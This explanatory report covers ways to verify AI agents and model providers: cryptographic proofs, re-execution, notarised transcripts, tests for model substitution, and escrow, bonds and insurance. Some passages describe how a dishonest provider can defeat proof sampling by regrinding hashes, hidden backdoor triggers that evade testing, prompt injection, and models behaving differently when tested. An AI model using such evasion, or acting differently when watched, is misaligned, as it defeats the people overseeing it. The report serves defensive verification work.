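Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation, as a simple test by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the operator says that multiplying *A* by *B* gives *C*, and each table has 1,000 rows and columns. The direct check takes a billion multiplications. But the verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

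*A(Br) = Cr*,

which takes about three million. If all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. With a prime of about two billion, that is one chance in two billion. The verifier still needs the tables for this test. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the more elaborate *sumcheck* protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of random questions. A billion terms takes 30 rounds, and commitments let the verifier ask about data it never sees in full.

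The same approach works for ordinary code. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which automatically turns the run of a normal program into equations. Its example is a laptop purchase between two agents. Each agent's identifier is a commitment to its program, and the agent must prove it is running that program, so a substituted program would fail the check. An operator could use this to prove that the $6,000 payment check ran on the chair order. As with attestation, though, the proof does not cover a rented model.

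### How long a proof takes

Proofs for large language models used to be very slow. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the VerInf system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which processes about 110 tokens per second with the same model, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of computing. The table compares FlashProve with three other systems, using figures from Infobae, Xia and colleagues, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

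| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 seconds |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 0.019 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | 0.009 seconds |

These systems prove somewhat different things, so the ranking is rough. Maverick uses about 17 billion of its parameters per token, which helps FlashProve. Attestable's figure comes from a company that hasn't published its code.

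Proving a model's output still takes far more computation than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its model, and a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds. At public GPU prices, that proof costs 6.4 cents, and one for 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents.

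Twenty-eight cents is negligible on a $5,920 order of chairs, and the wait is tolerable because the wholesaler could check the proof any time before shipping the chairs. The limit on text length is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of prompt and answer combined, which is probably less than one long product page. Sable ran out of memory at about 32,000 tokens, and an agent comparing several wholesalers could easily read more than that.

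### What these proofs cover

Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Companies normally serve models with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The rounding changes some words. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary serving matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number model too. In Solberg's tests, that model's top choice agreed with the original's at 86.3% of positions, but converting two newer models to whole numbers lowered their scores on standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

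Exactly what a proof establishes also matters. In FlashProve's main benchmark, each proof checked one generated token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but it allows tokens other than the model's top choice. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where the model stopped. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

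In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent design despite its name, the provider commits to a record of the floating-point run that actually served the customer and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, with an allowance for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could do almost half of the work incorrectly on every response and still pass. Song accepts this because the usual ways of saving money, such as sending the request to a smaller model, make nearly all of the work incorrect.

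If half of the work is wrong, ten random samples miss it only about once in a thousand times. Song nevertheless requires 105 samples from each of three categories, because the provider's own computer works out the samples from a hash of the record. A dishonest provider can change something trivial in the record, get a different set of samples, and repeat this in private until every sample lands on good work. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which gives a chance of success of at most

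*2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹*,

or about one in two trillion.

Even a flawless proof covers only the weights behind the published commitment, and those weights might be useless. Song cites the *Hollow-LLM* attack, in which a provider commits to a model that has the advertised size and structure but whose weights are mostly zeros or simple patterns, so it takes very little compute to run. The proof is still valid because every answer does come from the committed model. The office manager would therefore want the commitment to come from the model's developer, or from an auditor who has tested the weights, and not just from the operator.

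### Repeating the work

Re-execution is easier to understand. A checker receives the agent's prompt, its answer and the random numbers used to choose each word, runs the same model on its own machine, and compares the results. This requires no elaborate mathematics, but the checker must have the model's weights and the full prompt. The wholesaler would have neither, so in practice the checker would be an auditor whom the operator trusts to keep them secret.

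Unfortunately, two honest machines often produce different answers. The cause is again floating-point rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. With about seven digits of precision,

*(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0*,

because the 1 disappears in rounding, while

*(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1*.

AI chips add up thousands of terms in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The order can slightly change the total. If two words are almost equally likely, that small change can affect which one the model picks, and then every later word may change. *VeriLLM* (2025) concludes that exact checking is infeasible across different kinds of machines.

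One remedy is to fix the order of every operation so that all machines produce identical results. Verde, a system that Song describes, does this with a software library that slows a model on a single GPU by 58% to 98%. If two providers then report different results for the same job, a referee can compare their records halfway through, see which half contains the first difference, and keep halving until one step remains. A job with a million steps takes about 20 comparisons, after which the referee reruns only that step. This works if at least one provider is honest.

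The other remedy is to accept small differences. *TOPLOC*, a scheme from 2025, has the host save a record of some of the model's internal numbers, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the prompt and finished answer through its own copy of the model and tests whether the resulting numbers are close enough to the record. This is much faster than the original run because the model can process finished text all at once, but must generate new text one token at a time. In the published tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. Those results don't cover an attacker whose changes stay just within the tolerance.

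### The chance of catching a cheat

A checker needn't repeat everything. If it rechecks a random fraction *f* of all answers and the operator has altered *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*,

provided that a recheck always recognises an altered answer.

| Fraction rechecked | 1 altered answer | 10 altered answers | 100 altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
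| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

This works well against an operator that routinely serves a cheaper model, because *k* soon reaches the hundreds. It does little about an operator that cheats once, on its largest order of the year. An auditor can partly correct for that by rechecking large orders more often. The auditor must also choose which answers to check after the operator has committed to them, since an operator that knew the selection in advance would answer those requests honestly. Song suggests sampling for proofs too. Proving every response from even a very small model took about 103 times as long as running it, so the plan is to prove about 1% of them.

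The checkers may also cheat. *VeriLLM* describes the *verifier's dilemma*, in which nearly every answer is honest, so a checker can save money by reporting a match without running anything. If half of the checks are fake, a stated checking rate of 5% is actually 2.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten altered answers falls from 40% to 22%. The auditor's client could include answers that it knows to be wrong and see whether the checker flags them.

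### Notarising a web session

Most operators rent their model and can neither prove what it computed nor let anyone repeat the computation. They can document the messages exchanged between their server and the AI company's, but a saved copy doesn't prove what the AI company sent, because the two ends of an encrypted web connection share the same keys. The operator could have written the AI company's messages itself, and nobody could tell from the encryption.

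Grigor and colleagues use *notarised transcripts*, which they call Web Proofs, to get around this:

1. The host opens a connection to the AI company together with a *notary*, an independent service. Each holds only part of the key material, so neither can complete the session alone. The AI company doesn't have to change anything.
2. The host sends the prompt and receives the answer. The notary helps with the encryption but can't read the text.
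3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The host shows the verifier the parts it wants to reveal and keeps the rest secret, including its account password and perhaps its instructions.
5. The verifier checks those parts against the notary's signature and the identity of the AI company's server.

The overhead depends on the length of the conversation, not the size of the model. Grigor and colleagues measured total times typically less than three times that of a direct call, compared with 40 to 90 times for proving the model's calculations. A faster option is to send the traffic through a TEE that records it. This adds almost no delay, but the TEE handles the text unencrypted, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as prices.

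The notary is the weak point, because it can collude with the host to invent a conversation that never took place. Splitting the notary's job among several organisations makes this harder. The host can also mislead a verifier by hiding passages. For example, it could reveal the line "$145 a chair" and conceal the next one, "for orders of 100 or more". A verifier should therefore decide in advance which parts it needs to see.

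### VET's identity document and trading agent

Transcripts of single calls are evidence about an agent only if someone has specified what the agent should consist of. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), published by Grigor and colleagues in December 2025, introduced an *Agent Identity Document* for this. It lists the agent's model and tools, the address of each, hashes of the code that writes requests and reads replies, and the method for verifying each part. The hash of the document is the agent's identity, so an operator that replaces a tool creates a different agent. Unlike A2A's Agent Card, which describes what an agent can do, the document specifies how a stranger can check the agent's output.

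The verifier then checks that each part's proof is valid and that the parts fit together, with the reply from one step appearing in the prompt for the next. Grigor and colleagues prove that the whole is sound if every part is, but the whole also rests on every part's assumptions. If the model call depends on a notary and the price feed on a TEE, someone who corrupts either one can deceive the verifier.

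VeriTrade, the agent used to test the design, periodically decides how to change an investment portfolio and produces a proof of each decision. It uses notarised transcripts for calls to the model and a TEE for market prices. An investor could confirm that a trade followed from the model's actual answer and that the developer hadn't made it up, as some developers of crypto agents allegedly did.

VET treats the host as fully malicious but assumes that the AI company behaves as advertised. This leaves a gap for every agent that calls a closed model. The transcript shows that the AI company's server sent a particular answer, but any model name in that answer is just text from the same server, so the transcript would be equally valid if the company had quietly used a cheaper model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that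 users currently can't check which model answered. The AI company could close the gap by attaching a proof like FlashProve's to each answer, but according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, no lab currently plans to. Until one does, customers can only look for statistical signs of a swap.

### Proving only the convenient runs

None of these methods stops the wholesaler's operator from collecting twenty quotes and sending only the highest, with a valid proof attached. This is called *selective disclosure*, and Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't prevent it.

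As in attestation, a fresh random number from the buyer stops the operator from reusing an old quote, but the operator can still run the agent repeatedly on today's request until it gets an answer it likes. Sable prevents this by deriving the model's random choices from the buyer's number, so that repeating the same prompt always gives the same answer. The operator could still get a new answer by adding a space to the prompt, so it must also commit to the prompt before it learns the number.

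Sequence numbers would expose missing runs if someone other than the operator issued them. If each record carries a number and the hash of the previous record, an operator that shows runs 7 and 9 has to explain what happened to run 8. But an operator that issues its own numbers can make twenty versions of run 7 and delete nineteen. The AI company, for example, could issue the numbers by signing a running count of the calls from each account.

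A public log could do the same job. The operator would enter a hash of the prompt before each run, and the log would return the next number and a fresh random seed. Twenty attempts would leave twenty entries, and the office manager's software could request an explanation for so many runs on a simple request for a quote. But competitors could also see from the log how busy the agent is. And if the model's API doesn't accept a seed, the operator can make trial runs through another account and log only the attempts it wants seen.

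### A faithful run on a false page

If a false claim on a wholesaler's page steers the agent to the $149 chair, a notarised transcript of the page could supply the evidence that signed mandates lack. It would show that the wholesaler's server sent the claim, without needing the wholesaler's cooperation or signature. The operator would have to notarise pages routinely, before it knew which ones mattered, and somebody would still have to suspect that the claim was false.

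But the transcript shows only that the wholesaler made the claim. Song notes that a proof of the model's work doesn't cover whether outside data is true. Better cryptography won't change that. Suppose the operator proved every step: the approved program fetched the page, the approved model read it, the log includes every run, and the payment check ran. The agent would still have bought 40 chairs at $149, and the office manager's employer would still have paid $1,560 too much.

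## Testing a hidden agent by its answers

Testing an agent requires only permission to send it messages, whereas signatures, attestation and proofs require help from the operator, the host or the AI company. The tester asks questions or places trial orders and examines the responses. This can show with fairly little effort whether an API serves the advertised AI model, but it is much less conclusive about how an agent will behave.

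*Model substitution* means serving a different model from the one advertised. The operator of the office manager's app could do this to her, but a supplier could also do it to the operator. Many developers buy access to models from a *relay* (or gateway), a reseller that forwards their requests to AI companies, often for less than the official price. Because the relay chooses where to send each request, it can charge for an expensive model, use a cheap one and keep the difference, while the operator still receives fluent text.

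### Comparing two sets of answers

The model name in an answer doesn't prove which model wrote it. A single ordinary answer doesn't either, because the same model often answers the same question in different words. Testers therefore ask the suspect API and a trusted reference, usually the AI company's own API, the same questions many times and compare the two sets of answers.

They start from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is nothing to find. Here it means that both APIs give every possible answer with the same probability:

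*P(answer | question) = Q(answer | question)* for every question in the test,

where *P* describes the reference and *Q* the suspect. A *two-sample test* measures how far apart the two collections are. It then estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. Testers usually reject the null hypothesis if the answer is less than 5% of the time. Under that rule, they wrongly flag about 5% of honest APIs.

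One way to measure the gap is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin applied to AI APIs in 2024. It needs a score *k* for how similar two answers are:

*MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)*.

Here *x* and *x′* are two answers from the reference, and *y* and *y′* are two from the suspect. If both APIs run the same model, answers from different APIs resemble each other as much as answers from the same API, so the result is zero.

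Suppose a tester asks both APIs to pick 3 or 7 at random, and *k* is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they differ. The reference picks 7 in 80% of its answers and the suspect in 50%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two suspect answers match with probability 0.5, and so do one of each. Therefore

*MMD² = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18*.

If those percentages came from only ten answers per API, the gap could easily be due to chance. The tester can check this by mixing all twenty answers, splitting them at random into two groups of ten, recalculating the gap, and repeating this many times. About 35% of these random splits give a gap at least as large as the original one. With 100 answers from each API and the same percentages, fewer than 1 in 10,000 splits do.

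Comparing whole sentences requires a score that allows for partial matches, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same character. Such a score can cause false alarms. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an MMD test that flagged one company's copy of a Mistral model in every trial. The API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

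An API that passes the test may still be serving the wrong model. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it catches a real substitution.

### How much the tests catch

A relay can save money by serving a compressed copy of the right model, with each weight stored in fewer digits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found such copies hard to detect. The classifiers they trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Two-sample tests on text also had weak power in their experiments with smaller models. In the first version of the paper (April 2025), they had more success with *token probabilities*, which some APIs report to show how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. In the later version they are more pessimistic, because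 these probabilities vary too much in production even between runs of the original model. They recommend running the model in a TEE instead.

Zhu and colleagues' own test, from June 2025, is more sensitive but needs a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the suspect API, once each, and has the trusted copy answer each prompt 100 times. The copy then scores every answer by how highly it ranks each word among the possible next words. If the suspect API runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's 100 scores for that prompt. If its scores keep falling near one end, it is probably running something else. The test reliably detected hidden instructions that remove a model's safety limits, but it rarely detected 8-bit compression, the milder of the two kinds tried. A compressed copy that is so hard to tell from the original probably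 loses little quality, though the customer may be overpaying for it. Since the tester needs the model's weights, the method can't check a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude.

Relays can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. IRIS, a method from July 2026, looks for this by asking for random numbers or strings, because each model is bad at randomness in its own way. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, explain how the number of queries affects the result. If the relay diverts a fraction *ε* of requests, and a fraction *q* of the substitute's answers are recognisably odd, the chance of seeing at least one odd answer in *m* queries is

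*1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ*.

Halving the diverted share therefore roughly doubles the number of queries needed. One set of measurements took about 8 queries when the relay diverted 40% of requests, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. The error rates in the table below come from a stricter version of the test with 80 queries, and cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models that the researchers tried. The other 54 pairs, many of them close relatives, were too hard to tell apart.

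The third method in the table, SUMMARK, needs the provider's cooperation. Many reasoning models show the user a short summary of how they reached an answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of its vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model use the listed words more often in its summaries. The auditor then checks a summary by counting those words.

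| Test | What the tester needs | Queries | Substitutions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test (June 2025) | The model's weights | 100 | 39–64% for 4-bit copies and 5–13% for 8-bit copies, averaged over all mixtures with the original | Set at 5%; 6–9% when the same model ran on a different chip |
| IRIS (July 2026) | Sample answers from the real model and likely substitutes | 80 | 85% when 30% of answers came from another model | 1.7% |
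| SUMMARK (October 2026) | Marks that the provider agrees to add | One summary | 97.5–100% on average | 1% |

SUMMARK's figures are by far the best, but they come from models with only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The catch rate fell to 79% in a test that replaced many of the words, and in the worst case 63% of imitation summaries passed. The check also covers only the summary, so if the provider generates the answer separately, a valid summary is no evidence of which model wrote the answer.

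A flag from any of these tests can have an innocent cause. When the IRIS researchers compared companies that served the same open model, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, because the companies used different compression or chip software. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a relay with 250 requests to choose a letter, number or colour, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents. The test had high detection rates on 240 pairs of real and substitute models, but changing the model's settings could trigger a flag even when the model was the right one.

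The operator's instructions change the model's answers, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test a finished agent. If the office manager compared her app with the bare model, she would probably flag an honest operator. She would need a reference copy of the model with the same instructions, but the operator keeps those secret. The tests are much better suited to an operator that wants to check its own supplier.

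### How often relays serve another model

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied *shadow APIs*, services that resell well-known models without disclosing how they get access, in places where the AI companies don't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), a fingerprint test, which compares answers with those of known models, pointed to a different model from the one being sold. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-source model.

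The researchers also tried the fingerprint test on APIs whose real model they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest APIs would produce fewer than one false flag on average. But in four of the 11 flagged cases, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised. A provider trying to save money would be unlikely to make that substitution, so some of the 11 were probably not deliberate downgrades.

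*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between ten commercial gateways, measured with a system called GateScope. A classifier recognised 97% of the official API's answers as GPT-5's. For the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and five came within ten percentage points of the official figure. One gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices and token counts implied.

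The newest measurements, from November 2026, cover GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 20 relays factual questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. Chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The shadow-API study found no link between price and loss of accuracy, so paying full price is weak protection.

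The nine flagged relays out of 20 can't be used to estimate the share in the whole market, because Wu and colleagues didn't choose the relays at random and left out those that take only cryptocurrency or require large deposits. Changed instructions or stored answers could also have lowered the scores of a relay that used the right model. Still, all three studies found services whose answers differed substantially from the official ones, so an operator that buys from a relay has good reason to test it.

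The operator should be careful about accusing a relay based on one test. Suppose 10% of relays substitute models, and the operator uses a test with the fingerprint method's error rates. Of every 1,000 relays, the test would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 27, so 22% of the flagged relays would be honest. A second test of a different kind would remove many of the false alarms.

### From the model to its conduct

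A model can be the one advertised and still perform poorly. At all three shadow APIs, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut the model's reasoning to save money. A buyer's agent with the same weakness could pass an identity test and still compare three wholesalers badly.

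A tester can check some conduct against a clear rule, without a reference model. Wu and colleagues told the relays not to return tool calls, and four returned some anyway in the first round of tests. An agent that ran such a call might place an order. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. At one of them, account records showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

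It is harder to establish that an agent will rarely fail. Suppose somebody sends the office manager's agent on 300 trial purchases, drawn at random from the kind it will make, and none goes wrong. If the agent fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, so *p ≈ 3/n*.

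The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound. For 300 tests with no failures, the bound is 1%, and an agent with that failure rate would get about 1,000 of its next 100,000 purchases wrong. One failure among the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Random tests are even less useful against a fault that appears only with a particular trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 tests is

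*1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%*.

| Random tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the tests included a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 0.0015% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

A fault that would occur by accident only once in a million purchases can still be dangerous, because an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every message. The bound from testing applies only to inputs like those in the test, so it gives no protection against someone who chooses the input. Triggers can also be far rarer than one in a million, as in the undetectable backdoors that need a valid digital signature.

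Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on orders where they suspect trouble, such as those that are unusually large, come from new sellers or total just under the limit. The 3/*n* bound would then apply to those orders and not to purchases in general. Such tests should find many faults that depend on ordinary features of an order, but they won't find one triggered by a secret phrase.

### Test purchases and real ones

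Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Testing with real chair orders would be expensive, since 300 orders at $5,920 each would cost about $1.8 million before returns. A simulated shop costs very little, but it may lack the misleading product pages, confusing delivery options or bargaining sellers' agents found in real shops. Test results can depend heavily on the setting, as they did in the injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

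The tests must also be independent. Asking for the same 40 chairs 300 times gives good evidence about that request but little about how the agent handles orders for printers or catering. A provider or model that detects a test may also behave differently during it.

Even a representative test covers the agent only as it was at the time, before any later change to its instructions, model or memory. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven combinations gained or lost a flag. Some of those changes may be measurement noise, but a relay's clean result from last month is weak evidence of how it behaves today. In the worst case, the agent has a delayed fault, like the selling agent in the proof of Rice's theorem.

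### Repeated tests on live traffic

Regular testing deals with several of these problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues advise researchers who use shadow APIs to repeat a few checks every day or every few thousand requests. An operator can do better by checking a random sample of its customers' real purchases, since test requests may not resemble real use. The operator could compare the item, quantity and total in each sampled order with the customer's request.

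Suppose an update raises an agent's failure rate from 1% to 5%, and the operator checks 100 random purchases a day and investigates whenever five or more have failed. The operator has a 56% chance of noticing the change on any given day after the update, and a 92% chance of noticing it within three days. Before the update, the operator would have had a false alarm about once every ten months. A one-off test before the update would have missed the change.

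Repeated testing also produces more false alarms if the threshold is too loose. An operator that tests an honest relay every month at the usual 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The operator can use a stricter threshold or retest before acting.

Testing of this kind is good at catching a relay that carelessly swaps models, an update that makes an agent worse, and common faults such as wrong quantities. It can also expose steady favouritism towards a wholesaler that pays a commission, if an auditor gives the agent the same two offers many times and swaps the sellers' names in half of the runs. The auditor then applies a two-sample test to the agent's choices instead of its words. If the wholesaler's name raises its share of the choices from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs nearly 400 runs under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference,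 which is a modest number for an automated test.

Live checks work best for recognisable failures. A program can detect that 60 chairs arrived instead of 40, but it can detect that a $149 chair was a bad choice only if it also has data on an equally good one for $110. Customer ratings also miss such purchases when buyers never learn about the better option. To catch them, the operator would have to search the market again for each sampled order, preferably with a different model and without the page that misled the first one.

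## Limiting and allocating loss: escrow, bonds, reputation and liability

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes fail, so buyers and sellers also need ways to limit a loss and decide who pays for it. Without them, the market can suffer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can collapse when buyers cannot judge quality. His main example was used cars, and his model is called the market for lemons, after American slang for a bad car.

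### How sound sellers get driven out

Suppose a sound agent's service is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to supply, while an unsound agent's service is worth nothing and costs almost nothing to supply. If 60% of agents are sound and buyers can't tell which, buyers will offer at most 0.6 × $100 = $60. Sound agents would lose $10 per sale at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only unsound agents remain, they stop buying. Each lost sale of a sound service would have created $30 of value.

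If 75% of agents were sound, buyers would offer $75 and the sound sellers would stay, but they would earn $5 a sale instead of $30. If the share fell below 70%, the sound sellers would leave and the market would collapse.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this model to agents that hire one another through A2A or MCP. Publishing a list of skills is free, so a poor agent can publish the same list as a good one. Mittal proves that sellers may then stop investing in quality even if they stay in the market, because careful testing costs money and doesn't raise their price. Poor quality also compounds when agents delegate. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and fail independently, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

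Mittal proposes making a false claim cost the seller more than it earns. Buyers can set tasks whose answers they already know, independent testers can publish reproducible results, and a public record can penalize sellers for past failures. In a simulation, half of the sellers began with a success rate of 92% and the rest with 55%. Without checks, nearly all sellers stopped investing in quality within a few rounds, and buyers got a success rate of 55%. When a false claim cost 1.5 times what it earned, buyers continued to get about 92%. These rates are invented, and Mittal presents the simulation only as an illustration of the theory.

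The model assumes that sellers know their own quality. That fits a dishonest operator, but not one that doesn't know its agent has been compromised. Such an operator will make its usual claims in good faith and may have earned every credential it shows.

### Escrow

With escrow, a third party holds the $5,920 for the chairs and pays the wholesaler only after they arrive. If they don't arrive, the office manager's employer gets its money back, and nobody has to know what code the selling agent was running. The office manager should confirm the delivery herself, because the buying agent, if compromised, could confirm a delivery that never happened.

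Escrow protects the wholesaler too, provided that the payment into it can't be reversed. If a thief pays with a stolen card, the cardholder's bank may still reverse the payment after the chairs have shipped. The main cost of escrow is the delay in getting paid. If the wholesaler borrows at 8% a year, waiting ten days for $5,920 costs it about $13.

Escrow doesn't help much if a false claim steers the agent to a $149 chair when an equally good one costs $110. The forty chairs arrive as described, so the office manager releases the money.

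### The size of a bond

A bond is money that a seller or operator deposits in advance and loses if it cheats. Suppose cheating brings a gain *G*, the chance that somebody detects and proves it is *d*, and the bond is *S*. A cheat who gets away with it keeps *G*. One who gets caught has to return *G* and also loses *S*. The average profit from cheating is therefore

*(1 − d)G − dS*,

which is negative only if

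*S > G(1 − d)/d*.

If the cheat has already hidden or spent the money, nobody can recover it, and the bond has to exceed *G*/*d* instead. The table gives both figures for a gain of $6,000.

| Chance of detection | Bond needed if the cheat must return the gain | Bond needed if the cheat keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| 50% | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| 20% | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $114,000 | $120,000 |

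A bond must also grow with the number of sales it covers. A seller with a single $24,000 bond could take payment from ten customers on the same day, ship nothing, and gain $60,000.

Large bonds burden honest sellers. If an arbitrator wrongly rules against an honest wholesaler in one of every 200 sales, a $24,000 bond costs the wholesaler an average of $120 a sale, or about a fifth of its profit on the chairs at a 10% margin.

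Bonds work best for failures that are easy to recognise, such as a missing delivery. Overcharging for the chairs is much harder to recognise, because the buyer may never learn of the $110 chairs. If the seller gains the full $1,560 and only one such trick in 100 is discovered, the bond would have to exceed $154,440 to deter the seller, and no wholesaler would deposit that much to make a $5,960 sale.

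A bond posted by an agent's operator can't deter an outsider who hijacks the agent, since the outsider has no money at stake. But it gives the operator a reason to protect the agent, and it provides money to compensate the victim.

### Insured agents

Many small operators couldn't afford a $24,000 deposit. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Insured Agents*, propose that specialised insurers deposit the money for them:

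1. The insurer examines the agent, sets a premium and deposits collateral. The operator may have to put up a smaller sum, the deductible, which it loses if its agent misbehaves.
2. The agent shows proof of its cover to a customer before a sale.
3. A customer who suffers a loss files a claim. The insurer inspects the agent's private logs and pays or refuses.
4. If the insurer refuses, the customer can appeal to an outside verifier. Both sides deposit a bond, and the loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

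This arrangement suits hidden code because the operator can withhold its instructions from the wholesaler and still show its logs to an insurer, perhaps inside a TEE. The insurer risks its own money if it doesn't check them carefully.

Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium if the insurer's collateral covers the customer's loss, appeals are worth their cost, and the operator's deductible plus the value of its future business exceeds what it could gain by cheating. An established operator may meet the last condition easily, but a new one that plans to disappear has no future business to lose. If it could gain $6,000 by cheating, its deductible would have to exceed $6,000, so insurance would hardly reduce the deposit it has to make.

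The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. That is plausible in a dispute over whether 40 chairs arrived, but not in one over whether the agent chose well.

Hu and Chen acknowledge other problems, including insured operators that take less care and insurers that collude with them. The most serious may be that many agents share a model and can fail together. In a hypothetical case, an insurer covers 10,000 purchases of $6,000 each, and 0.1% of them fail. The insurer expects 10 claims and can break even on a premium of $6 per purchase. If a new prompt injection works on a tenth of the agents at once, the insurer faces 1,000 claims and owes $6 million.

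### A public reputation register

Reputation costs less than a bond because past customers supply the evidence for free. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording reputation on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It specifies separate registers for agents' identities, customers' feedback, and independent checks such as attestation reports or proofs of computation. The identity and feedback registers went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026.

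In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in those two registers on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 13, 2026. They also downloaded the files the entries pointed to and recorded transaction fees and payments to agents. They found no working version of the third register, for independent checks, on any of these blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
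|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
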